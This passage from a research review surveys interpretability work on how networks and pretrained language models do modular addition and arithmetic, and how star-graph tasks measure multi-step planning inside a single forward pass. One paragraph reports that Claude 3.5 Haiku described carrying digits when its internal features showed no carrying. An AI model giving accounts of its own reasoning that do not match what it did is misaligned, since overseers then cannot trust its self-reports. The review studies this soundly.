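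A feed-forward block can roughly double an angle using only absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. For t = 15°, this gives 0.71, where the exact value is 0.87. Replacing t with t − 45° in the formula approximates sin 2t and gives 0.37 instead of 0.50. Together, these values give a point at about 27°, which is still closest to 1 o'clock (30°). Trained networks use a more complicated combination of the same kind.

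The method gives a weak signal when the midpoint is near the centre. The midpoint of 6 and 7 is 0.97 from the centre, but the midpoint of 10 and 3 is only 0.26 from it. For opposite numbers such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, the midpoint is exactly at the centre, so one circle gives the same result for both pairs even though their sums differ. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some are nearly so. Pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another, so one circle can give a strong signal where another gives a weak one. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a pizza network, it got 32.8% of the sums right. With three circles it got 91.4%, and with six it got all of them.

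Zhong and colleagues also varied how far attention departed from equal weights. Networks with larger departures tended to show signs of the clock algorithm, and those with smaller departures tended to show signs of the pizza algorithm. Wider networks needed larger departures to become clocks. Many networks fitted neither description. Among the transformers that solved the task perfectly, only about a third of those with one layer arranged their numbers in clean circles, as did only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. They left these other solutions for later work.

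McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us split a calculation with a large modulus into several with smaller ones. For example, to add 10 and 3 modulo 12, we can add them modulo 3 and modulo 4, and we get 1 both times. The only number from 0 to 11 that leaves both remainders is 1, so that is the answer.

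A circle with steps of 120° does the first of these calculations, because numbers with the same remainder modulo 3 land on the same point. A circle with steps of 90° does the second. A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors, but each circle still puts some numbers close together. A unit in the network responds to one such group of nearby numbers, so it raises the scores of a set of possible answers rather than a single one. Different circles favour different sets, and the answer they have in common gets the highest total score.

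The number of circles can be small. McCracken and colleagues proved that if a network uses m circles chosen at random, then with probability at least ρ the correct answer beats every other one by more than δm, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the modulus. For n = 113, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, four circles are enough. For a modulus of a million, the figure is 12. In their experiments, the number of circles grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as the theory predicts. One kind of network was an exception. Networks with a single hidden layer that received each number as a separate input, with no learned vectors to represent it, used every possible circle.

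He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain how circles emerge in that kind of network. They trained a network with 512 hidden units on addition modulo 23. After training, the units together covered all 11 possible circles, and each unit responded to only one. Each unit starts with a random mixture of circles. For a simplified version of the network, they proved that the circle with the strongest and best-aligned starting weights grows exponentially faster than the others. Each trained unit gives a noisy signal, but the errors of units on the same circle largely cancel when the network adds their signals.

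The clock may not be a separate method in practice. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, trained 703 networks of each of four types on addition modulo 59. In their first layer, networks with ordinary attention and those with fixed attention had almost the same geometry, the disc of midpoints that defines the pizza. The researchers also found this disc in a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. A network that kept the two inputs separate at first had a torus instead, which becomes the disc when flattened in the right way. They conclude that the pure clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in training.

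This is good evidence that the early steps are shared, and the remainder account explains why a few circles are enough. Whether these networks all use one algorithm depends on how detailed the description is. Networks that use the disc, unlike those that use the torus, respond weakly to nearly opposite numbers, so two networks can work in the same general way and still be fragile on different inputs. Both papers assume that units follow sine waves, which fits most units well, though McCracken and colleagues needed more complicated waves for the later layers of transformers.

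The pizza networks also show that a heuristic and an exact algorithm can be hard to tell apart. A single circle is a heuristic that gets two thirds of the sums wrong, but six circles together get all 3,481 possible pairs right because they fail on different pairs. In the parity-first networks, by contrast, a correct parity can't make up for an unreliable remainder once the sequence gets too long.

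## How pretrained language models do arithmetic

People learn at school to add numbers one column at a time, from right to left, carrying a 1 whenever a column reaches ten. The number of steps grows with the number of digits, and a carry that starts in the last column can change the first digit. A language model that answers "226 − 68 =" without writing out any steps has to compute the answer in one forward pass. The small networks in the last section learned addition modulo a fixed number from clean examples of that task alone, while large language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text. Researchers disagree about whether the method large language models use counts as an algorithm.

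### Thousands of small rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied four open models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Each prompt had two whole numbers from 0 to 300, one of the four basic operators and an equals sign. Every number, including the answer, was a single token, so the model produced the whole answer in one pass.

Activation patching identified the parts of Llama3-8B that matter for arithmetic. The first feed-forward block adds information about each number. For example, one of its neurons responds to numbers above 100, and another to numbers ending in 8. A few attention heads then copy the two numbers and the operator to the final position, where the feed-forward blocks in the second half of the network compute the answer. Six heads are enough for addition, subtraction and division, but multiplication needs 20. A probe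 could reliably recover the answer only at the final position, from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

To check that they had found the important parts, Nikankin and colleagues replaced the activations of everything else with averages over many arithmetic prompts. The remaining parts recovered 96% of the correct answer's score, on a scale where 0% is the network with everything averaged and 100% is the intact network. In the later feed-forward blocks, 200 neurons per layer, about 1.5% of the total, were enough.

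A neuron here is a single unit of a feed-forward block. It responds to some inputs, and when it does, it can raise the scores of certain output tokens. Nikankin and colleagues plotted the response of each important neuron to every pair of numbers and found several kinds of rule:

- The result, or one of the numbers, lies in some range.
- It leaves a particular remainder when divided by a small number.
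- Its digits fit a pattern, such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place.
- The two numbers are equal, which in subtraction raises the score of 0.
- In division, the result is one of a few unrelated numbers, such as 4, 5 and 7.

A neuron counted as following a rule if the rule covered at least about 60% of the prompts that affected the neuron most. By this standard, 91% of the top 3,200 neurons for each operator followed at least one rule.

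For "226 − 68 =", one neuron in layer 24 responds because the result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to a single number, for example because 226 is even, and often pass information to later layers without favouring any answer directly. No one rule has to identify 158. To see how a few can do it together, suppose that two more neurons favour numbers ending in 8 and numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, and that each rule adds one point:

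| Candidate answer | 128 | 155 | 158 | 168 | 178 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ends in 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Remainder 2 after division by 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Only 158 satisfies all three rules. The real model adds up many more, with unequal weights and plenty of exceptions. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics.

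They tested the idea by switching neurons off. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on prompts that the rule covers fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on other prompts. The model still got most answers right because several rules support each one. In a second test, they switched off the neurons that best matched the rules that should apply to a given prompt. This lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons from rules that shouldn't apply.

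The explanation of the model's mistakes is weaker. In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, more rule neurons applied to the prompts the model got wrong than to those it got right, the opposite of what one would expect if mistakes happened because too few rules applied. The neurons' total score for the correct answer was only slightly lower on the prompts it got wrong.

Nikankin and colleagues also tracked Pythia-6.9B from training step 23,000, when it first did arithmetic reasonably well, to the end of training at step 143,000. The final rules appeared gradually. At every checkpoint, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, so there was no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier method. The small network that Nanda and colleagues studied, by contrast, first memorized its training pairs and later lost the memorized answers.

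### A rough size and a last digit

Anthropic found a similar combination of rules in its commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Circuit Tracing* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) describes the method. The researchers trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward blocks that uses up to 30 million features, which are usually easier to interpret than neurons. They could then trace how these features influence one another on a given prompt.

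On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", they found two main paths:

1. One path works with approximate sizes. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92.
2. The other path works with last digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for a sum ending in 5.

The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the answer. An estimate less than 5 away from the true sum is always enough to pick the right number. The model never has to carry, because the estimate already includes the carry from 6 + 9.

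The last-digit path can't do its work in a single step. Before a standard neuron applies its threshold, its input is a sum of one contribution from each number, g(x) + h(y). Suppose we want a neuron that responds only when the sum is 5. It has to respond to 1 + 4 and to 2 + 3. But

[g(1) + h(4)] + [g(2) + h(3)] = [g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)]

If both terms on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be too, so the neuron also responds to 1 + 3 or to 2 + 4. *Circuit Tracing* uses this argument to explain why the model has features for particular pairs of digits, such as "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". These features work like entries in a memorized addition table, and later features combine them. Even adding single digits therefore takes at least two sequential steps.

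Interventions mostly supported this account. When the researchers suppressed the feature for a first number ending in 6, the size path was largely unaffected and the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. But suppressing the feature for a second number ending in 9 gave 91, which doesn't end in 2 as 6 + 6 does, so the researchers warn against reading too much into the exact digits. The substitute also reproduces the original model imperfectly, and its largest version has an error of about 22% on the researchers' measure.

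When asked how it had got 95, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Its internal features in this longer conversation were the same as for the short prompt, with no sign of carrying. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model's explanation differs from its method because it learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do mental arithmetic without any such guide.

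The same addition features are also active in text that doesn't pose an arithmetic problem. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a companion paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread, describes a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the model can predict the year of volume 36 by adding 36 to 1959. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was active, and replacing it with the one for 9 and 9 changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998. The original feature was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where the model had to predict when a measurement ended from its starting minute and the usual duration. This is evidence against the model memorizing a separate answer for each kind of text, but it doesn't show how the model recognizes that it should add.

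### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from the way models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In these models, the vector for a number a is roughly a fixed linear combination of nine quantities:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

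The first quantity grows steadily with the number, and each cosine and sine pair places it on a circle that repeats after T numbers. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call the version with four circles a generalized helix. They propose that the models add by rotation, as in the clock method for modular addition. For 36 + 59, the angles are:

| Period | 36 | 59 | Sum | What the sum's angle gives |
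|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | An odd number |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | A multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | A last digit of 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on the last circle, so the other circles widen the margin between them, as in the small networks. The line distinguishes numbers such as 95 and 195, which have the same position on all four circles.

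Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the models use this structure by replacing a number's vector with its helix approximation. They changed the first number in GPT-J's prompts, which changed its answer, and then inserted either the original number's vector or an approximation of it. At the best layer, the original vector raised the original answer's score by 8.34 and the helix raised it by 7.21. An approximation using the nine directions along which the vectors vary most raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial of the same size by 3.09. So the helix captures most of what addition uses. It did worse than the nine directions on integer division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, which suggests that the vectors have other structure that matters for those tasks.

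The researchers traced the calculation in most detail in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of both numbers to the last position. Feed-forward blocks 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and later blocks turn it into an answer. About 1% of the neurons were enough to complete 80% of the prompts. When the researchers replaced the inputs to these neurons with waves of the four periods plus a linear term, the model kept about 75% of the accuracy it had with the actual inputs.

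Kantamneni and Tegmark did not find the step that combines the two helices. They suspect that the network multiplies sines and cosines, as the clock method requires, but they couldn't isolate the multiplication. Their main evidence for the clock is that the vector at the last position comes to resemble the helix of the sum. If a model represents all numbers as helices, though, it may represent the sum as one regardless of how it added the numbers. The helix is therefore well supported as a way of storing numbers, but the clock is less certain as a way of adding them. Kantamneni and Tegmark say that the clock may be one of several methods that a model uses together.

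This study and the one by Nikankin and colleagues both examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and their descriptions overlap a good deal. A neuron that responds to numbers ending in 8 does so once every ten numbers, and one that responds to a range of numbers can follow the line or the circle with the longest period. *Circuit Tracing* describes its features as essentially high-precision and low-precision versions of the helix method. It also reports important features that the circles don't describe, such as one for numbers beginning with 95.

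The studies tested the models under different conditions, though. Kantamneni and Tegmark used numbers below 100 and added instructions to the prompt, and GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right. Nikankin and colleagues used numbers up to 300 with no instructions, and GPT-J got 23% right. Both groups then analysed mainly the prompts the models answered correctly.

### Symbols, words, code and images

If the rules are part of a general ability to calculate, the same neurons should also work on a sum in a word problem or a program. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, 2026) tested this in three Llama-3 models by writing the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. They ranked the neurons separately for each format, and the overlap between formats was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. Removing the shared neurons quickly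 ruined performance in all three formats. Keeping only these neurons in the later feed-forward blocks preserved nearly all of the models' performance once the set was large enough.

A model sometimes solves a problem in one format and fails in another. Llama-3-8B got 96.9% of multiplications right in code, 75.4% in symbols and 65.3% in word problems. Naganna and colleagues copied the activations of the shared neurons from a successful run into a failed run on the same numbers written in symbols. This corrected more than 97% of failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication, while copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the formats share a circuit and that failures come from the circuit's activations.

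That conclusion fits the data, but the copied neurons are in the second half of the network and many of them respond to features of the result, so copying them is close to copying the answer. The experiment shows that the final steps work the same way across formats, but it doesn't show whether earlier steps do, such as finding the numbers in a story. The rules also matched only partly. On average, 30.6% of the shared neurons had exactly the same types of rule in all three formats, and for addition problems the figure was 53.9%.

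Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, extended the comparison to newer model families, testing three Qwen3 models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Each model used similar parts of its network to evaluate expressions such as 2 × 1 + 3 whether the prompt used numerals or number words. It used different parts when it only had to spell the expression out, so the task mattered more than the symbols in the prompt. The study compares which connections each task uses and doesn't examine the rules that individual neurons implement.

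*Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) compared text and image inputs in Google's Gemma4-12B-it. For each format, the researchers found 22 directions in the model's activations along which changes altered the answer. Using one format's directions in the other gave only 53.2% of the effect, but rotating and rescaling the changes first raised this to 91.4%. The model therefore arranges numbers in much the same way for both formats, but along different directions.

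The same study gives reason to doubt that the helix applies to every model. When Juan and colleagues kept only the 11 directions that best matched repeating waves, they recovered 84% of the effect in Llama3.1-8B but just 23% in Gemma 4.

### What single-token numbers leave out

Most of these studies used models that read a number such as 226 as a single token, not as separate digits, so the model has to learn that 226 ends in 6. Nikankin and colleagues point out that the column method depends on separate digits, and that models that read one digit at a time might work differently. Single-token answers also limit the tests to numbers below about 1,000.

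Small transformers trained on digits can learn a more orderly method. In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) found that a one-layer network trained on addition handled the digit positions in parallel, used different methods for different positions, and did badly on one rare type of problem. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a network on addition and verified its whole method, including the rare cases, with no known failures. Both networks were trained only on arithmetic, so the results show that a transformer can learn such methods, but not whether it does so from ordinary text.

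A language model that writes digits one at a time also has a problem that the column method avoids. It writes the leftmost digit first, before it has written any of the columns that might carry into it. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied this in Qwen3-4B with 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They define a quantity that they call the carry potential, which adds up the columns to the right of the current digit:

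Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the one after that, and so on. The carry is Φ rounded down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the hundreds column adds up to 5, and the columns to its right add up to 14 and 11. So Φ = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, the carry is 1 and the first digit of the answer is 6. (The full sum is 651.)

Wen and colleagues propose that the model makes a slightly noisy estimate of Φ and then rounds it. In the final layer, vectors for sums with the same column total formed a continuous strip, ordered by Φ. Errors clustered where Φ was close to a whole number, and the wrong digit was typically one too high or one too low. Probes could often recover the correct digit when the model wrote the wrong one, and a method that checked the column total against the estimated carry corrected many mistakes. Most of this evidence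 is about how the final layer arranges the results, so it doesn't show how earlier layers produce the estimate.

If the proposal is right, it explains why a method that works for short numbers fails on long ones. With two-digit numbers, an estimate within 5 of the sum is enough. With k columns to the right, Φ can be as little as 1/10^k below a whole number. Each extra digit may therefore require another decimal place of precision in the estimate, while the column method needs only more steps.

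Gemma 4 also writes numbers digit by digit, but Juan and colleagues found that it has often worked out a two-digit result before writing the first digit. They took activations that represent the result but hardly affect the next token, and changed them to match a number that differs only in its second digit, such as 57 instead of 52. The model still wrote the first digit with a probability of about 0.97, and then wrote the substituted second digit in 77.6% of cases. So a model may do much of the calculation in the first forward pass, even when it has a separate pass for each digit. The experiment covered only results below 100.

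### Whether this counts as an algorithm

Nikankin and colleagues say the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorized sums. The claim concerns both correctness and structure.

Combining ranges and remainders can give exact answers. If the ranges give an estimate that is always within 5 of the sum, and the remainders always give the right last digit, the two together give the right answer for every pair of numbers. McCracken and colleagues argued that small networks add in a similar way, by combining several remainders. In computer science, such a procedure would count as an algorithm if it specified the estimate's maximum error and covered every case, so finding neurons that respond to ranges and remainders doesn't by itself rule one out. The stronger evidence for heuristics is that the models' neurons miss cases they should cover and that the models make mistakes. Llama3-8B, for example,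 got 97% of additions right but only 84% of multiplications.

The structure also has more order than the word "bag" suggests. The digit-pair features in Claude 3.5 Haiku must come before the features for the sum, and Nikankin and colleagues themselves found neurons that prepare information for later layers. But the model doesn't work like the column method, which completes one part of the answer and uses it to start the next. Almost none of Haiku's features represent the full answer until the last layers, and *Circuit Tracing* concludes that the model uses several heuristics rather than one coherent program.

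None of these descriptions is complete enough to settle how the models do arithmetic. The 96% figure is evidence that Nikankin and colleagues found the right components, but not that the named rules explain what those components do. Their tests removed neurons, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to neurons with a formula and lost about a quarter of the accuracy. For now, the most reasonable description is that the models use an approximate parallel method that works over a limited range of numbers. Nobody has shown that the method extends to numbers of any length, so it is a parallel shortcut in this report's sense only within that range.

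The rival readings should differ most clearly on numbers that a model has not seen together, or not seen at all:

| How the model adds | A new pair of familiar numbers | Numbers longer than any in training |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized sums | Fails | Fails |
| A bag of heuristics | Usually right, wrong where the rules are weak | Fails where no rules cover the range |
| Rotation on a helix | Right if both numbers have accurate positions | Right only if the helix continues that far |
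| Column by column | Right | Right, given enough steps |

Existing evidence counts against pure memorization. The small networks that learned modular addition could add pairs they had never seen, and Haiku used its addition features in citations and tables. But a model has probably read most sums of two-digit numbers many times, so high accuracy on them doesn't distinguish heuristics from rotation. Typical mistakes may not distinguish them either. If the four circles count equally, the correct answer scores 4, numbers ten away score 3.81 and its neighbours score 1.12, so rotation predicts errors of ten. A slightly wrong estimate combined with a correct last digit would also produce errors of ten.

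The helix may not simply continue past 99. In GPT-J, the position of number vectors along their main direction of variation jumps sharply at 100, and Kantamneni and Tegmark infer that the model represents three-digit numbers differently. A rule learned for numbers below 100 might therefore not carry over to larger ones. None of these studies of pretrained models controlled which sums appeared in training. To separate the readings, researchers would have to train a language model on text with chosen pairs of numbers removed, and then test it on those pairs.

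## Star graphs as a test of looking ahead

In arithmetic, a rule that covers only part of the problem still helps, because knowing that the answer lies between 150 and 180 rules out most wrong answers. High accuracy therefore doesn't show how many steps a model can link in one forward pass. Researchers designed a path-finding task to measure this more directly. On this task, a model that completes only part of the procedure does no better than guessing, so a score above chance is evidence that the model carried out several dependent steps without writing them down.

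A star graph has one central point, the source, and k branches of equal length leading away from it. The points are called nodes, and the links between them are called edges. The target is the last node on one of the branches. A model receives the edges in random order, along with the source and the target, and has to output the first node on the branch that leads to the target.

### A star with three branches

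Suppose that k = 3 and each branch has three nodes. The source is node 7. One branch runs from 7 through 2 and 9 to 4, another through 5 and 1 to 8, and the last through 3 and 6 to 0. The target is 8. The model sees only a shuffled list of edges:

9–4, 5–1, 7–3, 1–8, 6–0, 7–2, 3–6, 7–5, 2–9

Three edges contain 7, so the answer must be 3, 2 or 5. Nothing else near the source narrows the choice, because each of these nodes has exactly one other neighbour, the branches are equally long, and the labels are random. A model that has learned only to output a neighbour of the source is right one time in three.

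Tracing back from the target works because the path never forks. Node 8 appears in only one edge, 1–8, so the node before it is 1. The other edge containing 1 is 5–1, which leads to 5. The other edge containing 5 is 7–5, and 7 is the source, so the answer is 5. Each lookup needs the result of the one before. A model that stops after the first lookup has found node 1 but still can't tell which of the source's three neighbours leads there.

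A model could also start at the source and follow all the branches at once until one of them reaches 8. That takes the same number of sequential steps, but the model must keep track of k places at a time. Following the branches one after another could take up to k times as many steps. Joining neighbouring edges into longer and longer stretches, as in an associative scan, would take fewer steps.

### Copying the correct path

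The task comes from *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024). In their version, the model had to write the whole path, which is 7, 5, 1, 8 in the example. In standard training, a language model predicts each token given the correct earlier tokens, so to predict the node after 5, it only has to find the edge that leads on from 5. This works for every node except the first one after the source, without using the target. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues.

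The trick is easy to learn, and once a model has learned it, most of the path provides no further training signal. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) explains that the model must then learn to trace a branch back from its end using the signal from the first node alone.

Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that one node is too little to learn from. Suppose that at each step the model could learn any of ten operations, such as "find this node in the list and take the one before it". Four steps then allow 10,000 combinations. Only the correct combination predicts the first node better than chance, so a model with three of the four operations right gets no signal that it is close. For l steps and |C| possible operations, they prove that learning from the first node alone takes time at least on the order of |C|^l. The proof assumes that a single wrong operation reduces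 the prediction to chance and that the learner has to try combinations blindly.

Bachmann and Nagarajan tested a small transformer trained from scratch, the pretrained model GPT-2 Large and the recurrent model Mamba. They trained each on 200,000 graphs until it fitted them. On new graphs of exactly the same shape, all three models picked the right branch about as often as guessing would. When the researchers supplied a random neighbour of the source as the first node, the models followed that branch to its end almost every time, except on graphs with many branches, where training was harder. Because Mamba failed too, the researchers blame next-token training rather than the transformer's design.

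### Changing what the model has to predict

Bachmann and Nagarajan tried two remedies. In the first, they replaced the correct path in the training input with placeholder tokens, so the model had to predict every node from the graph alone. Most models couldn't fit even the training graphs this way, but on some of the easier graphs, models learned the task and solved new examples. GPT-2 Large learned the later nodes of the path before the earlier ones, as expected if it was working backwards from the target.

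In the second remedy, the model wrote the path in reverse, from the target to the source. Each node is then a single lookup away from the node just written, and even models trained from scratch could learn the task. This shows the individual lookups are easy to learn. Reversing the path doesn't teach a model to look ahead silently, since the model writes out all the steps.

Other researchers have kept the original order and changed the training objective to reward a network for information about tokens beyond the next one. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), a two-layer transformer trained to predict two tokens at a time developed an attention pattern that pointed from the target to the node before it, while the same network trained on one token at a time did not. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) compared several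 objectives on stars with up to five branches. On the largest graphs, only the networks that also learned to predict the order of upcoming tokens solved every test example. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained networks to predict their own next internal state.

These successes suggest that the original failure came from the training signal. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) draws the same conclusion, because next-token training fails even with plenty of data, although a transformer can represent the solution and can learn it under a slightly different objective.

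### Training on one depth at a time

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) asked how far ahead a model can learn to look without seeing the intermediate steps in training. They required the model to output only the first node, so there was no path to copy. They also trained each model on graphs of a single size, so it couldn't learn short branches first and then extend the method to longer ones.

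They counted one latent planning step for each edge between the target and the source, which makes three steps in the example above. They left out branches of two nodes, where the answer is just the target's neighbour. Starting with three steps, they trained five fresh copies of a model, one each on stars with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches. If any copy beat chance, they moved on to branches one node longer.

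Chance depends on the number of branches, so they converted accuracy into a skill score:

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1. With three branches, a model that is right two thirds of the time scores 0.5. A result counted as better than chance only if guessing would match it at most once in 100,000 tries.

Their smallest model was an eight-layer transformer with 1.6 million weights, trained from scratch. The others were pretrained language models that they fine-tuned, meaning that they trained them further on this task: four open Qwen models from Alibaba and OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table gives each model's skill at the greatest depth it learned:

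| Model | Training graphs | Steps | 2 branches | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 100,000 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10,000 | 4 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,000 | 5 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.01 |
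| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.96 | −0.05 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

With branches one node longer, every model was at chance, however many branches the star had. Larger models did better on stars with many branches, but GPT-4o learned to look only two steps further ahead than a network with 1.6 million weights. The size of the graph doesn't explain the limit, because GPT-4o easily learned a star with ten branches of three nodes (31 nodes in total) but couldn't learn one with two branches of six nodes (13 in total).

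Xu and colleagues present the small transformer's success at three steps as a correction to the complete failure that Bachmann and Nagarajan reported. The two results don't conflict where they overlap. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) reports that the earlier models failed on graphs as small as two branches with five nodes on each path. Those graphs need four steps, since the five nodes include the source, and the small transformer in *The Depth Ceiling* also failed at four steps.

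The model failed there even though it had no path to copy, so copying can't be the cause in this case. That leaves the other part of the original explanation, the all-or-nothing signal from a single answer, which seems to be enough to stop a model from learning the longer procedure.

The training curves fit this account. A model first learned to name any neighbour of the source, which brought its accuracy up to chance. It then either jumped abruptly to near-perfect accuracy or stayed at chance on new graphs while it memorized the training examples. With ten branches, the small transformer didn't complete even the first stage, but the fine-tuned language models always completed it and failed only at the second.

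More capacity didn't help the small transformer either. Xu and colleagues tried 16 and 32 layers, up to eight attention heads and vectors four times as long, and none of these networks learned four steps. The gaps in the table also suggest that the failures came from training. Qwen3-32B learned five steps with four or five branches but not with two or three, although smaller stars have less to keep track of. A limit on what the model can compute would be unlikely to produce that pattern, which looks more like the erratic training that Liu and colleagues saw with automata.

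### Discovering a strategy and executing it

A low score after training on deep graphs could have either of two causes. Training may have failed to find a procedure that the network could run, or the network may have learned the procedure but be unable to execute it within its layers.

Xu and colleagues separated the two by testing models at depths they had not trained on. Models trained only on five-step graphs did better than chance on graphs that needed six, seven and eight steps, though accuracy fell with depth. Models trained on six, seven or eight steps never rose above chance. So a model could carry out a strategy at depths where training failed to produce it.

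Most models were also nearly perfect on graphs shallower than those they had trained on. A model that always made the same number of lookups would run past the source on a short branch, so these models must somehow adjust to the branch's length.

Qwen2.5-7B may have learned the cruder version. It trained on three steps, the shortest depth in the study, and didn't generalize to four. In 95% of its mistakes on longer branches, it named a node that was on the correct branch but too far from the source. In a star with four nodes per branch, a model that always makes two lookups back from the target would make this kind of error. These errors were a substantial share of every fine-tuned model's mistakes, but a smaller share for the stronger models. Xu and colleagues suspect that larger models learn several strategies at once. The errors also explain why some skill scores fell well below zero,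 since a model that stops too early is always wrong, while guessing among the source's neighbours is sometimes right.

Writing out the steps removed the difficulty almost entirely. When Xu and colleagues trained the Qwen models to write the nodes from the target back to the answer, all four learned within about 20 training updates and were nearly perfect even at 20 steps, the most the researchers tried. The small transformer also solved 20 steps with up to five branches, though not with ten. Each written node gives the model a separate training signal and another forward pass, which makes both discovery and execution easier. The experiment shows that the task is simple, but it can't by itself show that discovery is the bottleneck.

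Another experiment comes closer to doing that. The researchers trained the small transformer to write all the steps, then removed them from the training examples one at a time until it had to give the answer directly. With two branches, it could then look six steps ahead, twice as far as the same design had reached when trained on answers alone. With three, four or five branches it still managed only three steps, and with ten it stayed at chance even at three. So some of the small network's failures at four to six steps occurred because training didn't find a solution the network could represent, but its limited capacity may explain others.

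Larger models can solve much deeper graphs with help of this kind. In *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?*, Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) gave models a training signal for each hidden step of the same task. These models solved graphs at least five times deeper than models trained only on answers did, so eight steps is not a general limit on execution. This is expected from theory, since *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) shows that how far a transformer can look ahead may grow exponentially with its number of layers.

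A model also doesn't always need to see the intermediate steps. Small transformers trained on a mixture of shallow and deep problems can look at least 15 steps ahead, and *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (Gatmiry, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) found that gradually harder problems let models learn hidden steps from answers alone. The easy problems help because a partly correct procedure can solve them. Xu and colleagues deliberately left out such problems, so their limit of five applies to learning a fixed depth from final answers. The limit could be higher with ordinary training data, which contains problems of many depths.

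Pretraining may already have provided some of this help. Before fine-tuning, and without examples in the prompt, Qwen3-8B beat chance at three steps and GPT-4o at four. Fine-tuning took each only one step further. These models may have extended and sharpened an ability they already had rather than discovered a new one. If so, the all-or-nothing signal would be less of an obstacle for them than for a network that starts from random weights.

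### Signs of tracing back

To find out how the small transformer solved the task, Xu and colleagues examined its attention from the last input token, the position that produces the answer. They measured what share of the attention on edges fell on the correct branch. Equal attention to all edges would give a share of 1/k.

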